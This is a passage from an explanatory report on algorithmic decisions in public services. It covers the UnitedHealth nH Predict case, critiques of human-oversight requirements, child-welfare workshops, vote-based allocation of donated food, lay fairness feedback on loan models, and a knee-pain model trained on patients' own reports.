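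In its *Order* (March 2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The documents cover how the tool works, how the company's AI review board oversaw it and how managers evaluated the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a reason to investigate, but other changes at the company could also have raised the rate. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

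The patients want to represent everyone in the same position, but the court had not approved this when UnitedHealth filed its answer in September. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) requires them to apply for approval by December 31, 2026. Lokken broke his leg in 2022, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

### Whether requiring a human reviewer protects people

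Ben Green, who ran the risk score experiments with Chen, argues that legal requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the oversight expected of them, which people generally cannot. The requirement then gives a false sense of security. It lets an agency adopt a flawed tool that it could not otherwise have defended, because the agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

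Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a human reviewer can make a system seem more acceptable. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers. They then asked 223 people online to judge a city's plan for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Some read that an AI would decide whether to send the owner a warning, while others read that a civil servant would decide after evaluating the AI's output. The researchers also varied the type of model and whether it used public records or camera footage.

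Participants rated the civil servant with the AI as more able, more benevolent and more honest than the AI alone. The pair's average benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for the AI alone. Participants who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to consider the process fair, but benevolence made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other two. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on its own.

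Yurrita and colleagues conclude that adding a person made the process seem fairer because it made the decision-maker seem more able and honest. The experiment randomly assigned the scenarios but not these impressions, so its evidence for this explanation is weaker than its evidence that adding a person made the process seem fairer. The civil servant's role may also matter, since two earlier studies in which a person only supervised the AI found no significant difference in perceived fairness.

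Participants thought better of the system when the civil servant had the power to decide, even though none of them learned whether the civil servant corrected any errors. Green fears that oversight rules can legitimise a bad tool in this way. People may be right to value a human decision-maker, but their approval is poor evidence that the decision-maker protects them.

One reply to Green is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Züger and colleagues describe work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof that lists nine roles for a person in an automated process, such as justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and slowing the process down. A claimant may reasonably want to explain a missed deadline to someone who can understand the explanation, even if that person would make as many mistakes as the software. But an agency that relies on this argument should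 say so, because a reviewer whose job is to listen may not make decisions more accurate.

Another reply to Green is that some reviewers do improve decisions, as the Colorado teams seem to have done. But the same arrangement failed to help elsewhere, so the reply supports his demand for evidence more than it refutes him.

His criticism also applies less to appeals than to routine approval. A caseworker who approves hundreds of recommendations usually sees much the same records that the model used. A reviewer who hears an appeal also gets the affected person's account and perhaps a document missing from the original file. Weak routine oversight is therefore a poor reason to abolish the right to appeal. But a reviewer who sees only the original file will have the same problem as the caseworker.

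Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which accounts of human error drew attention away from how operators and machines had to work together.

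One option is to give reviewers enough control over decisions to justify holding them responsible. Züger and colleagues argue that nobody should have to accept liability for an outcome they can't influence, and the AI Act similarly requires that reviewers have training and authority. But those requirements don't settle who should be liable when a trained reviewer with ten minutes per case misses an error.

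A recommendation can also shield the person who follows it from blame, as Albright argued about Kentucky's judges. But in a public scandal, managers may still blame the caseworkers who accepted the software's advice.

What the agency does next matters more to the affected person than which employee it blames. If the agency disciplines a caseworker for wrongly stopping a payment but doesn't change the software, another caseworker will receive the same recommendation about the next claimant.

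## Asking affected people and learning from their reports

An agency can ask people about its decisions without waiting for them to appeal. Suppose the invented benefits agency stops 800 payments a month, 160 of them wrongly. If staff phoned 50 of those 800 people at random and all of them answered, they would on average speak to 10 who should still be getting paid. The developers learn of about as many errors through appeals, 9 a month, but the calls would also reach people who never read the letter.

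Calls like these can uncover mistakes in how a rule was applied. People who want to dispute the rule itself, or the use of a model at all, need a say earlier.

### What families and workers object to

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, report on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child protection, agency employees and service providers. They found that participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system. The researchers recommended more transparency and better communication. Their team included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built Allegheny's tool.

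Reactions depended on what the agency would do with the prediction. Chouldechova's (2020) slides about the workshops, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, report that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

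An agency could respond by not using the tool for this purpose, or by using it without telling mothers. The second option would probably make mothers more comfortable without protecting them from mistakes in the tool's data.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly child protection workers and parents who had been through the system, including some who were both. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

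Many participants said that agencies punish families who need support, and that a model would help agencies punish more of them. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Participants also disputed what the data measure. A model may count six earlier cases against a family, but the head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, saw them as six times the system had failed to help.

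Allegheny's staff had different complaints. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there. Staff said the score did not account for the context of a call. In one case it seemed to be high mainly because the records wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also wanted to know more about how the tool worked, but the county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate what they entered.

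Developers can act on complaints like these, and in 2018 they added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted it included. They can't resolve the parents' main complaint by making the scores more accurate, because those parents object to what the agency does with the scores even when they are accurate.

Stapleton and colleagues found, however, that parents and workers often agreed. In one workshop, all four participants were child protection workers who favoured abolishing the system, while several highly critical parents wanted to shrink and reform it. Doubts about the data are also common among staff. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of a child welfare agency, 15 participants, or 75 percent, had significant concerns about the data behind algorithms.

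Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. Kawakami and colleagues asked staff how to improve a tool they already used, while Stapleton's team opened discussion of whether the tool should exist. Brown and colleagues recommend better communication, while Stapleton's team concludes that agencies should not use these models, even though Chouldechova worked on both studies.

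Neither set of workshops can show what most families think. Stapleton and colleagues recruited about a third of their participants through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, and the rest mainly through contacts in social work. They included few people who had been in foster care and nobody under 18, although these tools are meant to protect children.

### Whether people can refuse

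In 1969 the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder. On the lower rungs, officials ask for opinions on details, and on the higher ones, the public shares control over whether a project goes ahead. Stapleton and colleagues place their work higher on the ladder than earlier studies because they set no limits on what could be discussed. But they admit that child protection agencies have no reason to listen to them. Researchers who work with an agency have more influence, though usually only after the agency has decided to have a model.

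One participant suspected that the models' inventors were running the workshops to collect objections and prepare answers to them. The researchers had said they were independent of any agency, but the suspicion would have been reasonable if a tool's developers had run the consultation.

People can stop a tool by organising themselves. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, according to Stapleton and colleagues. An agency could give people similar power without a campaign by promising, before consulting them, to drop the tool if they reject it. It would also have to decide whose rejection counts, since an advocacy group and a random sample of local parents might disagree.

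Without such a promise, the meaning of "participation" is unclear. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory AI has no shared principles, so the word can cover very different amounts of influence. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

Some affected people would rather have a different tool. Participants in the Stapleton workshops suggested software that advises teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when *not* to report it. They also suggested using the data to evaluate agencies. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a precedent for the second idea, Turkopticon, which lets low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, evaluate the people who hire them.

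### Voting on who gets donated food

Other projects accept that there will be an algorithm and let people shape its rule. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff called dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day. Twenty percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

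A fairer rule might mean longer drives, because donors are often in wealthier areas. The researchers asked 23 participants how to balance fairness against driving distance. The participants were charity staff, volunteers, and people from donor and recipient organisations.

Each participant got a model of their own views. The researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews, including the distance to the recipient, the poverty rate among its clients and the time since its last donation. Participants then saw pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. From these answers, the software estimated how much each factor mattered to that person, using

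value of a recipient = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the recipient and each β is the weight the participant seems to give it. Someone who dislikes long drives would have a negative weight for distance.

Participants could also write a rule by giving points to each factor. They could then compare the decisions of this model with those of the model learned from their answers, and keep the one that represented them better. Writing a rule made some people reconsider, and they could then answer a new set of comparisons. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants in the food project answered up to 100 comparisons, and that the resulting models correctly predicted about 90 percent of their choices.

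When a donation arrives, each model ranks all possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, under which a recipient ranked k out of m gets m − k points from each model. With three recipients, the top choice gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets none.

| Points for one donation (invented example) | Volunteer | Donor | Pantry worker | Charity employee | Total |
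|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter nearby | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pantry across town | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Distant pantry in a poor area | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The pantry across town wins the vote, although more voters rank the shelter first. The dispatcher sees the ranked list, with each group's average ranking, and makes the decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on past donations. It distributed them more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency, measured by how far the food travels. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. These results are good evidence that people without technical training can set such a rule, but a test on old records can't show whether volunteers would accept the trips it recommends.

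The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explain that clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. That may be a reasonable substitute, but including clients could change the result. If three clients joined the invented vote and each ranked the distant pantry first and the nearby shelter last, the distant pantry would win with 9 points to 8 for the pantry across town.

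The participants were also almost all white, and 14 of the 16 who gave their background had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues attributed this to relying on volunteers and planned to recruit more people from minority groups.

Recipients can't use a vote to say that the charity should be doing something else. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes this objection to preference-based systems in general, using the example of algorithms that assign pupils to schools. It disputes the assumptions that people have fixed preferences among the available options, that these preferences capture everything they value, and that adding them up shows what is best for the group. For example, a parent can rank five schools honestly but mainly want the nearest one to improve.

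In Pittsburgh, the researchers chose the method for adding up votes. A newer process, *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), lets participants make part of that choice. Before the algorithm allocates anything, they decide together how it should balance individual votes against shared values. Afterwards, each person gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget, so they can check what effect their vote had.

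Taking part takes time. The Pittsburgh participants attended up to five individual sessions, and eight of the 23 dropped out after the early ones because their schedules or jobs changed. The researchers offered $10 an hour, partly because participants were also supplying research data. An agency with no research grant might expect people to do the same work unpaid, which would favour those who can afford to.

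*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests WeBuildAI's voting as one way to govern systems built from many people's models. It also proposes sharing the proceeds according to how much each contribution improves the result. The researchers did not put collective governance into practice; they assembled and ran the systems themselves. Sharing proceeds would be of little use to a food charity or a child protection agency, which has none to share and would have to pay people for their time.

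### Lay feedback on loan decisions

The food project asked people to rank options, while *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to judge individual decisions. In its first study, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes looking through 1,000 loan applications with a model's decisions. They marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change how much weight the model gave each fact about an applicant. The researchers reversed the decisions marked unfair, added them to the training data and retrained the model.

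One measure of fairness is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. Pooling everyone's feedback improved this ratio slightly. For gender it rose from 0.76 to 0.77, for age from 0.46 to 0.47, and for marital status from 0.65 to between 0.66 and 0.68, depending on how the researchers used the feedback. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

These participants could not see how their feedback affected the model. In the second study, 66 people judged up to 100 applications while the model retrained after each response. They watched two fairness measures change and could undo their last step. Afterwards, the researchers again combined the feedback into one model.

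| Second study, pooled model | Before feedback | After "unfair" labels | After labels and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio for marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio for age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

Acceptance rates mostly became less equal, especially by age. The test set had only 1,000 applications, so the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that people improve fairness measures when they are shown them.

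Participants may have wanted a different kind of fairness. When asked what fairness meant for loans, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, 25 chose not disproportionately disadvantaging protected groups, and 9 chose treating similar people similarly. The first two aims can conflict, because a lender that ignores age can still accept far fewer young applicants if they earn less. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other fact about the applicant, cutting it by 63 percent on average. Standard fairness measures would not have flagged car ownership, because they usually cover only characteristics such as gender and age.

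Pooling the answers hides such disagreements. In the second study, only objections changed the labels. If three people called a refusal unfair and ten others reviewed it and found nothing wrong, the training data would include the three objections but not the ten others' judgments. WeBuildAI's voting counts every participant, though it too produces a single result that some will dislike.

Taka and colleagues worry that "bad actors" might deliberately make a model less fair, and suggest ignoring people who consistently give poor feedback. They recognise that what counts as poor depends on the chosen measure. A participant who wants more weight on years in a job could lower the fairness ratio for age without any ill will. A developer who removed that person's feedback would be imposing the developer's own definition of fairness.

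The participants were also members of the public recruited through a paid research website, not people a lender had turned down. Seventeen complained of too much information or too little time, and the researchers recommend allowing at least an hour.

### Patients' pain as the label

People can also contribute what they know about themselves without judging a model. The cost-based health score went wrong because spending was a bad stand-in for illness. Slides from the National Academies summarise a study that trained a model on patients' own reports of knee pain.

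Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade the arthritis in their X-rays as equally severe. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, is adding to the pain, or the grades leave out something inside the knee. Researchers developed the standard grading system decades ago among white British patients, so it may not include causes of pain that are more common in other groups.

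The study used data on 4,172 patients who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score that each patient had reported for that knee, then tested it on patients who were not in the training data. Because the model's only input was the X-ray, any pain it could predict had to be related to something in the image.

| Gap in pain between Black and other patients (100-point scale) | Points | Share of the gap explained |
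|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 | – |
| Same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Same severity according to the model | 6.1 | 43% |

The model explained 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grades did (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). It also explained twice as much of the gap by income and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

Training on patients' reports was only part of the reason the model explained more of the racial gap in pain than the grades did. It also mattered which patients were in the training data. The model explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades when it was trained without any Black patients, and an average of 4.9 times as much when training sets of the same size included them. Patients' reports made it possible to detect causes of pain that the grades left out, and the model detected more of them when its training data included the patients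 who had them. The researchers also checked that the model was not simply inferring race from the X-ray, and found that it still predicted pain among patients of the same race.

More than half the gap remains unexplained, and the model predicts any one person's pain poorly. It accounted for 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grades. The researchers also don't know which features of the image it relies on. In a simulation, using its score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11 to 22 percent. No patient's treatment changed, so the study can't show whether those operations would have relieved the pain.

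Hospitals could train more models this way if they had the data. They already store X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays matched to patients' reports of pain are much harder to find, according to the National Academies slides. Someone has to ask the patients, who have to give their time and agree to let researchers link their answers to their records.

Collecting such reports is harder still where the agency has power over the people it asks. *The Devil is in the Details*, an analysis of the values built into Allegheny's tool, cites work showing that extracting data from communities can be dehumanising and traumatic. A child protection agency could ask parents whether an investigation had helped, as a useful check on a model trained to predict removals. But a parent who admits that things at home have got worse gives the agency a reason to come back. An independent body could collect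 the answers and pass on only the totals. The agency could not use these to label individual cases, but it would learn whether families thought its visits had helped.
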